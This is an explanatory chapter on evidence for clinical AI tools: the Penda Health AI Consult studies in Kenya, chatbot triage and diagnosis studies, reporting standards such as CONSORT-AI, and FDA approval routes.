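Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has completed three years of training and a one-year internship and often has no senior colleague to ask. In January 2025 Penda introduced the second version of AI Consult, a tool inside its electronic records. When an officer finishes part of the record, such as the diagnosis, the software sends the notes to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which rates them green, yellow or red. Green means no concerns, and yellow shows a bell that the officer can click for advice. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before going on, though the officer still makes every decision.

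Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then graded the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used it. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

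The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. Together with the percentages, this implies that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Most of the errors the physicians marked evidently did not leave the patient feeling ill a week later. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, only 4.3% of those treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it said they were not feeling better, though about 60% of patients gave no answer. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

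The physicians also graded the consultations from written records, so an officer who asked about a cough but didn't write down the answer would appear to have taken a poor history. AI Consult prompts officers to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. Better note-taking may therefore explain some of the improvement, particularly in history-taking, where errors fell most (by 32%). It is less likely to explain the fall in wrong prescriptions.

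Korom and colleagues repeated the grading with two OpenAI models. Clinicians with the tool made 22% fewer treatment errors according to GPT-4.1 and 19% fewer according to o3, compared with 13% fewer according to the physicians who graded them. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may give higher grades to notes that clinicians wrote to satisfy another model. A clinic that used a model to grade its own AI tool could therefore overestimate the benefit.

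### The trial that followed patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) tested whether patients did better when clinical officers used AI Consult. The trial randomized 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients at all 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in the trial's design or analysis.

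The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days. A treatment failed if the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The odds are failures divided by non-failures, so a ratio below 1 favours the tool. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported "a 23% decrease in treatment failures", which is the adjusted estimate, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

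The two results can point in opposite directions because the two groups attended different clinics. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw an officer without the tool and 90 saw one with it. At Kawangware the numbers were 24 and 329. If patients at some clinics are sicker than at others, the raw rates partly compare clinics. In this invented example, the tool cuts failures by a fifth at both clinics:

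| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) |
| Clinic B | 45 of 1,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 2,500 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) | 72 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The overall rate is higher with the tool only because more of that group's patients went to clinic B. Adjustment removes this effect by comparing patients within each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal in their trial, but the uneven split is the most likely cause. Differences between officers could also have contributed to the reversal, since an officer who saw many patients counts for more in the raw rate.

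The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the tool's effect. But as in the Saudi sepsis trial, any benefit appears only after adjustment, so it depends on the statistical model. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. Their method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so this is weaker support than it seems. The earlier study had reduced the problem by dividing the clinicians evenly within each clinic.

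### What a 2% failure rate does to a trial

A trial of more than 9,000 patients sounds large, but its precision depends mostly on how many of them have the outcome. The uncertainty in an odds ratio is easiest to calculate on a logarithmic scale. Ignoring the adjustment, the standard error of its logarithm is:

√(1/102 + 1/94 + 1/4,591 + 1/4,560) ≈ 0.14

The last two terms come from the 9,151 patients whose treatment did not fail and add almost nothing, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 196 failures. A standard error of 0.14 means the confidence interval reaches about a third above the estimate and a quarter below it. The real interval is wider, partly because patients who see the same officer tend to have similar results.

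Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. To have a good chance of a significant result, a tool that comments on notes would have had to prevent half of all treatment failures. By the formula used earlier for bowel cancer, detecting that fall takes about 2,300 patients per group, or 3,500 with their allowance for similarity among each officer's patients. With the same allowance, detecting a fall from 2% to 1.5% would take about 16,000 per group. The comparison group's failure rate was 2.0%, as their calculation assumed, so the problem was the size of the effect they hoped for and not, as they write, that failures were rarer than expected.

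Measuring the tool's effect on more serious outcomes would require a far larger trial. Only 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went to hospital. Detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, a senior author of the trial, told NPR it would take about 139,000.

The trial's best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. If that applied to all of Penda's 400,000 visits a year, the tool would prevent about 2,000 failures, but the true figure could range from 5,200 prevented to 400 caused. The model cost four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower in the group with the tool. That saving comes from an analysis planned after the trial and leaves out the cost of building and supporting the software.

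A clinic could reasonably keep such a cheap tool without proof that it helps. The evidence that it does no harm is also incomplete. The independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 serious adverse events to the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms and had no non-inferiority margin set in advance.

### From correct advice to a changed outcome

To prevent a treatment failure, AI Consult must detect a real problem and give the right advice, the officer must follow it, and the change in care must make a difference to the patient. The trial provides figures on the quality of the advice and whether officers followed it. The family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.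 The reviewers thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 cases.

Correct advice prevents a treatment failure only if the clinician acts on it and the better treatment works. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 patients would have a treatment failure, and that clinicians' mistakes cause ten of those. The tool gives correct advice about nine of the ten mistakes, clinicians act on it in three cases, and the better treatment works in two. The failure rate would then fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. A trial would need about 73,000 patients per group to detect that difference, and more after accounting for similarity among each clinician's patients.

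Officers can learn to follow more of the advice. In the first month of the earlier study, clinicians with the tool left red warnings unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about as often as clinicians for whom the tool ran silently. Penda then coached them, appointed a champion at each clinic and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. They went on to leave warnings unresolved in only 20% of visits, and the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool. A clinic that installs similar software without coaching would probably get results closer to those of the first month.

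Korom and colleagues describe two deaths that show why uptake matters, because the tool gave correct advice in both cases and it made no difference. One patient was a young adult with chest pain. The tool was running silently and flagged the need for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician did not have access to it. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician had access. The tool recommended oxygen, but red warnings did not display reliably at that stage, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

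Clinicians also learned from the tool. Among those who had it, the share of visits that began with a red rating fell from 45% to 35%. The trial started at the same clinics four days after the earlier study ended. If some clinicians in the trial's comparison group had already used AI Consult, they may have kept habits they learned from it, which would have made the tool's effect look smaller.

Better decisions can also fail to change outcomes, because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's authors, makes this point in NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). A child with a cold will usually be well in two weeks even if the clinician prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. Untreated high blood pressure does its damage over years,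 but the trial followed patients for only 14 days.

One of Penda's officers told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The tool flagged a fast heart rate, the officer listened to the boy's heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. The tool may have made a great difference to that child, but such cases are too rare to change an average over thousands of patients.

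The trial also raises doubts about how much the decisions themselves improved. The reviewers graded 2,000 records, and the odds of a better grade for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. The researchers found no such gain when they counted specific actions. Among patients with a high fever, officers gave antibiotics to 76% in the group with the tool and 79% in the other group. Officers with the tool were also no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Some of these patient groups were small, so the trial could have missed moderate improvements. But we would expect this contrast between grades and actions if the tool improved the notes more than the care.

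Patients' own reports are not a reliable substitute for either measure. In the earlier study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients who expected an antibiotic and did not get one may have looked for it elsewhere. A clinic that counted such visits as failures would penalize officers for prescribing correctly.

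### Members of the public using chatbots

When a patient consults a chatbot directly, no clinician supplies the relevant facts or filters the answer. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of use in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what condition the patient might have and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, Cohere's Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

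When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. They did no better than the comparison group on either measure.

The loss occurred in the conversations between participants and models. Participants often left out details that the model needed, and the models sometimes listed several possibilities without making clear which was most likely. Some participants left the right condition out of their final answer even though the model had named it. Bean and colleagues also had language models play the patients, but these simulated conversations did not predict how real people would fare. A developer that tests its chatbot only on simulated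 patients could therefore miss the main problem.

The participants were not ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or read the answer more closely, while fear and pain could make the conversation go worse. The study shows that a model's score on complete case descriptions does not predict what its users will decide, but it did not test how people who are ill would behave.

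Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, and published the results in February 2026 as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's sex and race to produce 960 prompts. In 52% of the responses to emergencies, the service recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognized textbook emergencies such as stroke, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, to see a doctor within a day or two.

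OpenAI told The Guardian that it welcomed independent research, but that the study did not reflect typical use of the service and that it continually updates its models. The first objection is partly fair, because a real user can answer follow-up questions and a single written case gives the service little chance to ask any. But real use could also produce worse results, since the Oxford participants did much worse than the models did when the models were given complete descriptions. The second objection applies equally to favourable results, which an update can also make out of date. The 52% figure is imprecise because the 960 responses came from only 60 underlying cases.

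### Google's chatbot in a Boston clinic

Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) leads the conversation, which could reduce the number of missing details. It asks about symptoms, chooses each question based on what information it still needs, and summarizes the patient's account so the patient can correct it. In earlier studies with actors playing patients, it matched or beat primary care doctors on several measures.

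*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with real patients at a Boston hospital's primary care practice. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the journal version in October. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment and received a list of possible diagnoses, and their clinician received the transcript. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it for any of four reasons, including possible harm. Of the 114 patients who began a chat, 100 finished it, and 98 of those attended the appointment.

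The supervisors stopped no chats. According to the preprint, they made remarks to three patients, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats. A serious error could be fairly common and still not appear in a study of 98 patients. The study also left out pregnant patients, people with mental health complaints and anyone clinic staff had judged to need emergency care, so it could not show whether AMIE recognizes the kind of emergency that ChatGPT Health missed.

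AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%), and the first diagnosis listed was correct in 55 (56%). These figures are probably somewhat too high. In 52 cases no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list beforehand. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in those cases than in the 46 where a test had confirmed the diagnosis.

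The comparison with clinicians has a similar weakness. Physicians who did not know the source of each plan rated AMIE and the clinicians about equally on diagnosis and on the safety of treatment, and rated the clinicians higher on practicality and cost. But many of the clinicians had AMIE's transcript, so their diagnoses were not independent of AMIE. The clinicians also had the advantage of having seen the patient, which AMIE had not.

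AMIE's 90% and the Oxford participants' 34.5% measure different things. Brodeur and colleagues scored AMIE's list, which could contain up to seven diagnoses, while the Oxford team scored what people concluded for themselves. A patient who reads seven possibilities may still worry about the wrong one, so the gap between the figures does not show that a chatbot that asks good questions solves the problem.

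The study was a sensible early test. In 33 of 44 survey responses (75%), clinicians who had read the transcript said it helped them prepare. But the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that AMIE shortened visits, improved diagnoses or helped patients. A useful next trial would randomize patients to AMIE or an ordinary questionnaire before the appointment.

### Older models and newer ones

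All these studies tested models that their developers have since surpassed. Both Penda studies used GPT-4o, as did one group in the Oxford study, and OpenAI's strongest public model is now GPT-6.2 Astra. Brodeur and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations, then switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies were too slow. Google's current model is Gemini 4. ChatGPT Health is a service, and OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing the name.

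Even the exact model version used in the Kenyan trial is uncertain. Agweyu and colleagues name the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they enrolled their first patients in April 2025. Either the model changed during the trial or the date is wrong.

A newer model would probably give better advice, but how much that helps depends on where the older one fell short. At Penda, 92% of the reviewed advice was already appropriate. If officers responded to warnings as before, perfect advice would increase the number of useful warnings by less than a tenth. A better model might add more by catching problems that GPT-4o missed. The reviewers looked only at red alerts, so they did not measure how often the tool missed problems. Korom and colleagues do describe three cases in which it failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one in which a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

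The Oxford result is harder to extrapolate to newer models. The models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases on their own, so more medical knowledge could raise that figure only slightly. But newer models may be better at the weak points, which were asking for missing details and explaining which possibility matters most. Only a new study with people could show whether they are. By contrast, researchers can repeat the ChatGPT Health test on each new version without recruiting patients, so its 52% figure should not be used for long to describe the service.

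Clinics might not use the strongest model available. Penda chose GPT-4o partly because slower reasoning models would have given their advice after the officer had moved on, and the Boston team gave up some capability for speed halfway through. *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* (Palepu, 2026) describes a newer version of AMIE that holds video consultations, which Google has tested in simulated settings.

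## Reporting standards for studies of medical AI

Medical journals use reporting standards, which are checklists of facts that a published study must disclose. Since 2020, researchers have written several for AI. One required fact is the software version, which remains unclear for the Kenyan trial even though its researchers followed the relevant standard. The standards make studies easier to judge, but none sets how good a result must be before a hospital uses the system.

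### What a checklist can enforce

If a paper leaves out how the researchers chose their patients, or what happened to those who dropped out, readers can't tell whether the result is biased. CONSORT, the standard for reports of randomized trials, dates from 1996, and many journals require it. Authors fill in a checklist with the page on which each required item appears, and editors can send back a paper that leaves items out.

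Editors can easily check that a paper contains a statement about errors, but not that the statement is true. They also see the paper only after the study is over, although researchers who know the checklist in advance can plan to collect what it covers. Journals have no power over a company that publishes nothing. Hospitals that adopted version 1 of Epic's sepsis model could have learned from a full published report how Epic had identified sepsis and which predictors the model used, but no journal could make Epic write one. Journals have just as little power over the developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models). Those developers' reporting rules come from elsewhere.

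A checklist's content comes from expert agreement. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) describes how this worked for CONSORT-AI, the extension of CONSORT to AI. The team drafted 29 possible items, and 103 people, including clinicians, statisticians, regulators and patients, rated them in a survey. A group of 31 then met for two days in January 2020 and kept the items that at least 80% voted for. An item on poor-quality input data got only 77% but passed with 97% after rewording. The group had few finished trials to learn from. In May 2019, Liu and colleagues had found 316 registered AI trials, only seven of which had published results.

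### Standards for each kind of study

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies that build or test a model for predicting a diagnosis or a future outcome, whether the model uses machine learning or older statistical methods. Researchers who follow it describe how they prepared the data, which would include the change of image format that disabled the Toronto kidney model. They also list differences between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it, and report accuracy for important subgroups, such as men and women. For a new model, they explain how users should handle poor or missing inputs and how much expertise users need.

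Studies of language models need to report additional items. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, a 2026 review of radiology research, points out that a model can give different answers to the same question, and that its developer may have trained it on public data that included the test cases. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* covers the wording of prompts, the settings that control how much answers vary, and human oversight. It is a "living guideline", intended to be updated over time.

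*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) sets the reporting standard for studies that compare an AI system's diagnoses with a trusted reference, such as a biopsy. Authors who follow it explain what the system is for and how it fits into an existing or new workflow. They also describe where the data came from and consider whether the system is less accurate for some groups of patients.

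DECIDE-AI, the guideline by Vasey and colleagues, covers studies of medical AI in early clinical use. Researchers following it report any changes to the system during the study, such as the Boston team's switch to a faster model after 50 conversations. They also report how often and why users disagreed with the system, and whether users worked with it differently as they gained experience.

SPIRIT-AI, one of two standards for larger trials, applies to the protocol, the plan that researchers write before a trial starts. In it they name the software version and explain how they will look for the system's errors. Readers can later compare the plan with the results. The registry entry for PROTEUS, the British heart trial, shows that the trial replaced its main measure about six months into recruitment. The Kenyan trial kept its planned main measure. Its sponsor, the health organization PATH,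 published the protocol in March 2025, the month before enrolment began. The summary in PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025) lists return visits for unresolved problems, emergency care and safety concerns, which match the final main measure.

CONSORT-AI applies to the finished report. Six of its 14 items concern the system and its use:

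- the version of the algorithm
- how the researchers obtained and selected the input data
- what they did about poor or missing inputs
- what people had to do to prepare the inputs, and how much expertise that took
- what the system produced, such as a probability or an alarm
- how its output affected decisions.

The item on poor inputs matters because a system may return no result for some patients. In PROTEUS, the software rejected 26% of the scans in one analysis of the AI group. Without that figure, readers might assume that clinicians had an AI result for everyone in the group.

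Under another item, authors report any analysis of errors or explain why they did none. Liu and colleagues warn that AI can make mistakes that are hard to foresee or detect, and that a widely used system could repeat them on a large scale. The 2020 group left out systems that keep learning during use because it knew of no concrete examples in health care. Language models that run on a developer's servers now raise a similar problem, since the developer can change the model during a trial.

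CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, covers studies that test chatbots' health advice. Researchers who follow it identify the model, give their prompts and the dates they used them, and state whether each question started a new conversation. The dates are especially useful for a service such as ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI can change the underlying model.

| Standard | Year | Kind of study | Items |
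|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | 2024 | Building or testing a prediction model | 27, with 52 subitems |
| TRIPOD-LLM | 2025 | Building or testing a language model for health care | 19, with 50 subitems |
| STARD-AI | 2025 | Diagnostic accuracy | 40 |
| DECIDE-AI | 2022 | Early live use | 17 on AI, with 28 subitems, and 10 general ones |
| SPIRIT-AI | 2020 | Trial protocol | 15, added to the general SPIRIT list |
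| CONSORT-AI | 2020 | Trial report | 14, added to the general CONSORT list |
| CHART | 2025 | Chatbot health advice | 12, with 39 subitems |

### Risk of bias

Collins and colleagues say that TRIPOD+AI is not a tool for judging a study's quality, and they refer readers to PROBAST+AI for that. PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, is a set of questions about a study's patients, predictors, outcomes and analysis. Reviewers use the answers to judge how likely the study's methods are to have distorted its results.

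If a paper reports that its sepsis model uses antibiotic orders as a predictor, it meets the TRIPOD+AI item on defining predictors. A reviewer using PROBAST+AI should still be concerned, because the orders partly reflect clinicians' existing suspicion of sepsis, as they did in version 1 of Epic's model.

*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists*, a 2026 review, labels PROBAST+AI a reporting guideline, though it is a tool for assessing risk of bias. A hospital that confused the two kinds of tool might take a completed TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist as evidence that a study was sound. Even a low risk of bias does not mean that a model is good, since a well-run study can show that a model predicts barely better than guessing.

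### Whether researchers follow the standards

Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, checked 65 trials published in the two years after CONSORT-AI appeared. They checked each trial against the 14 CONSORT-AI items and the 37 items and subitems of the general CONSORT list. The median trial met 90% of these 51 items.

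That figure hides some serious gaps, because many trials left out the same things:

| Item | Trials that met it |
|---|---|
| Version of the algorithm | 20% |
| Where to find the full protocol | 31% |
| Whether others can get the system or its code | 42% |
| Who generated the random sequence and assigned participants | 51% |
| Handling of poor or missing inputs | 63% |
| Rules for which input data to include | 74% |
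| Analysis of errors, or a reason for not doing one | 77% |

A trial report could miss the first five of these items, meet the other 46 and still score 90%. Its readers would not know which version of the software the researchers tested, whether they could get it, or how it handled a blurred scan.

The percentages also reflect lenient scoring. Martindale and colleagues counted an item as met if it did not apply to the trial, and they did not require authors to name the type of model. Authors could meet the item on errors by justifying why they had not analysed any. Although 77% of trials met that item, Martindale and colleagues write that relatively few reported the results of an error analysis. They also found it hard to define an error for some systems, such as a chatbot that offers therapy.

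Evidence from different trials is hard to combine when the reports omit the software version. If one trial of a polyp detector succeeds and a later one fails, the company may have changed the software in between, or the endoscopists in the later trial may have been more skilled. Without version numbers, a reviewer can't rule out a software change, and a hospital buying the current product can't tell whether either trial tested it.

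Only two of the 52 journals that published the trials required CONSORT-AI, and one recommended it, while 28 required the general CONSORT checklist. Only ten of the 65 trials reported using CONSORT-AI, and they met a median of 96% of the items, compared with 84% for trials that mentioned no standard. Careful researchers are probably more likely to use a checklist, so this difference does not prove that CONSORT-AI improved the reports. The two trials in journals that required CONSORT-AI met every item, but two are too few to show the effect of a requirement. Martindale and colleagues found no significant change in reporting over the two years.

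Older standards have had modest effects. *STARD 2015* cites evaluations showing that papers reported an average of 1.4 more items (confidence interval 0.7 to 2.2) after the first STARD checklist, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, was published in 2003. More recent checklists may have done better, but journals should not expect publishing a checklist to fix reporting by itself. Martindale and colleagues suggest that submission systems could automatically send authors the right checklist when they select a study type. Checking papers by hand is slow, and *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials* (2025) explores whether language models could compare trial reports with CONSORT-AI.

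Reporting is also incomplete in research on language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied TRIPOD-LLM to studies of kidney medicine. Many papers omitted details of their prompts and data, and few shared code or addressed fairness. Many of the studies probably predate TRIPOD-LLM, so these results serve more as a baseline for later comparison than as a measure of compliance. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of the randomized trials naming a language model identified it precisely, which suggests that poor reporting of model versions has continued. Their figure is not directly comparable with the 20%, because they excluded trials that named no model and accepted an access date in place of a version.

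### The Kenyan trial against five items

The report of the Kenyan trial is a favourable test of CONSORT-AI. Agweyu and colleagues state that they followed it, and two of its lead authors, Xiaoxuan Liu and Alastair Denniston, worked on the trial. The main article still leaves gaps on most of these five items:

| CONSORT-AI item | What the article discloses | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Version | AI Consult 2.0, using the "May 2025 release" of GPT-4o, with its settings | Which GPT-4o model officers used, since enrolment began in April 2025 |
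| Poor or missing inputs | Which parts of the patient's record the model received | What happened when notes were incomplete or wrong |
| Effect of the output on decisions | The three colours, officers' freedom to ignore advice, and how often they followed it in 1,000 red alerts | Whether officers had any training in using the tool |
| Error analysis | Physicians' ratings of the advice in those 1,000 alerts | What the unsafe advice was, and how often the tool missed a problem |
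| Access | A public copy of the full instructions given to the model, and terms for getting a demonstration copy | Little, although OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o itself |

On a strict reading, the article does not meet the version item. OpenAI's model page, *GPT-4o*, lists fixed versions from May, August and November 2024, but none from 2025. "May 2025" may be a mistake for May 2024, or it may refer to something other than a fixed version, so a researcher who wanted to repeat the trial would not know which model to use. An editor who checked only whether the article names a version would still count the item as met.

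CONSORT-AI also covers whether a trial tested the same version of the AI as the earlier studies that justified the trial. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool in the earlier Penda study "almost identical" to the one they tested but do not list the differences. That makes it harder to explain why the earlier study found fewer errors while the trial found no clear benefit for patients.

The gap on inputs matters more for this tool than for many others because its input is whatever the officer types. If the officer doesn't record that a child is breathing fast, the model can't flag it, and a green rating could be falsely reassuring. Knowing how often notes were too thin for useful advice would help other clinics decide whether to improve their record-keeping before buying such a tool.

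The article does best on the access item. Anyone can read the model's instructions for when to show a red alert. Researchers can also request a working demonstration for a $700 set-up fee and up to $500 a month. A sceptical team could feed it invented cases and count the problems it misses.

A reviewer who accepted any relevant statement could give the article four out of five, while one who required usable answers might give it two. The score also would not reveal that the article contradicts itself. The methods section states that the main analysis included patients whose visits departed from the trial's plan in ways that could have put them in the wrong group, but the results section reports that 254 such patients were excluded. The patient counts match the results section, since subtracting these 254 and the 90 lost to follow-up from the 9,691 enrolled leaves the 9,347 analysed.

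At the trial's overall failure rate of about 2%, roughly five of the 254 would have had a treatment failure, so leaving out the 254 probably changed little. But the general CONSORT checklist does cover how many patients each analysis included and whether researchers kept them in their original groups. The article addresses both points but gives conflicting answers, so a completed checklist doesn't remove the need for careful reading.

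### Why full disclosure is not enough

A completely reported study can still be weak. Suppose a hospital tests a polyp detector on 40 patients with one expert endoscopist and counts polyps of any size. The hospital could honestly report every CONSORT-AI item, including that it set the sample size by enrolling everyone who came in during one month, but the study would provide almost no evidence about cancer or other endoscopists.

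Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *RISED* that the trial standards specify what a report must contain, but not what numerical result a system must achieve before a trial is worthwhile. They propose tests on stored data, most of which give a result of pass, fail or inconclusive. One checks whether a model's output changes when hospitals record the same facts differently. Another compares accuracy across patient groups, and a third measures how many decisions change when the alert threshold changes.

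Bellibatlu and colleagues tried the tests on a model built from 99,492 American hospital records of people with diabetes. It easily passed the first test. It failed the second because its AUROC differed by 0.26 between groups, and the third because moving the threshold changed the decision for up to 49.1% of patients. A hospital that looked only at the overall AUROC would have missed both problems. But the researchers chose the pass marks themselves, drawing on earlier research. The tests could screen out poor candidates for a trial, but they can't replace a trial because a model that passed could still fail to help anyone.

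Defenders of reporting standards can reply that nobody can apply a threshold to evidence researchers have not disclosed. Collins and colleagues argue that poor reporting can hide flaws that would harm patients if a hospital used the model. At Mass General Brigham, version 2 of Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.89 across all encounters but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. If a regulator required an AUROC of at least 0.80, the model would pass or fail depending on which patients the developer counted, and the regulator could not tell which figure it had received unless the report described those patients.

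Disclosure also lets readers find weaknesses that the authors did not emphasize. Agweyu and colleagues published the assumptions behind their sample size, so anyone can work out that their trial was too small to detect a modest benefit.

Defenders of reporting standards are right that disclosure has to come first, but disclosure does not settle how much evidence is enough. A single pass mark for all medical AI would be a poor solution, because the acceptable error rate depends on the harm an error causes and on what staff would do without the system. Missing one polyp in ten might be acceptable in software that assists an endoscopist who is also watching the screen, but it would be much harder to accept in a system that decided alone which patients could skip a colonoscopy.

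## Permission granted in stages: medical regulators and Utah's prescribing pilots

Medical regulators already require stronger evidence for riskier products. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this through separate routes to market, and England's NICE through tiers. Utah began trying another method in January 2026. It lets a few companies' AI systems prescribe certain medicines, with a physician approving every prescription at first and lighter checks later.

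### The FDA's three routes

The FDA sorts medical devices, including much medical software, into three classes by risk. A company that wants to sell an AI device usually takes one of three routes:

| Route | When it applies | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already legally on sale | The new device has the same intended use and is as safe and effective as the earlier one |
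| De Novo | The device is new in kind, with low to moderate risk | It is reasonably safe and effective under controls that the FDA sets for that kind of device |
| Premarket approval | The device is in the highest-risk class | It is reasonably safe and effective, usually on the evidence of clinical studies |

About 97% of the more than 1,000 AI devices on the FDA's public list were cleared through the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with an earlier one that need not have used AI. The company doesn't have to show that patients do better, and for software that reads images it can often rely on accuracy on stored cases. Comparison is a sensible way to handle small variations on a proven product, but the earlier device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one. Clearance also doesn't show that clinicians make better decisions with the device. EchoGo Pro, for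 example, was already cleared when PROTEUS, a trial of its use, missed its endpoint.

Software changes more often than most devices, so the FDA lets companies get updates approved in advance. Its guidance on these "predetermined change control plans", finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, covers the changes a company intends to make, how it will test each one, and what benefits and risks it expects. For example, the maker of a sepsis model could agree to retrain it on each hospital's records, provided sensitivity on a local test set stayed above a fixed level. This controls accuracy between versions, though staff might still respond differently to the new version's alerts.

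Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians needs no FDA permission if it doesn't analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can check the basis for its advice. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of this exemption. It no longer intends to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software merely for giving a single recommendation, if only one option makes clinical sense. A tool like Penda's AI Consult, which comments on typed notes, might qualify in the United States if it showed its reasons. A clinic buying such a tool would then have to ask for the evidence itself, because the FDA would not have seen any. The exemption does not cover software that advises patients directly.

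### IDx-DR and accuracy bars fixed in advance

In April 2018 the FDA used the De Novo route to authorize IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. Staff in a primary care office photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either a visit to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months, without needing a clinician to interpret the photographs.

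Because no human reader would catch the software's mistakes, its accuracy mattered more than a polyp detector's does. Before the trial, the developers set minimums of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for detecting more-than-mild disease. They enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, and an independent reading centre graded more detailed images to establish who had the disease. Among the 819 people in the main analysis, IDx-DR flagged 173 of the 198 with more-than-mild disease (87.4%) and cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%).

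Because the thresholds were fixed in advance, nobody could choose a flattering one after seeing the results. But they were less strict than they look. With only 198 true cases, the confidence interval for sensitivity runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true figure could be below the 85% threshold. IDx-DR would have failed on sensitivity if the whole interval had needed to be above the threshold, as in a non-inferiority trial.

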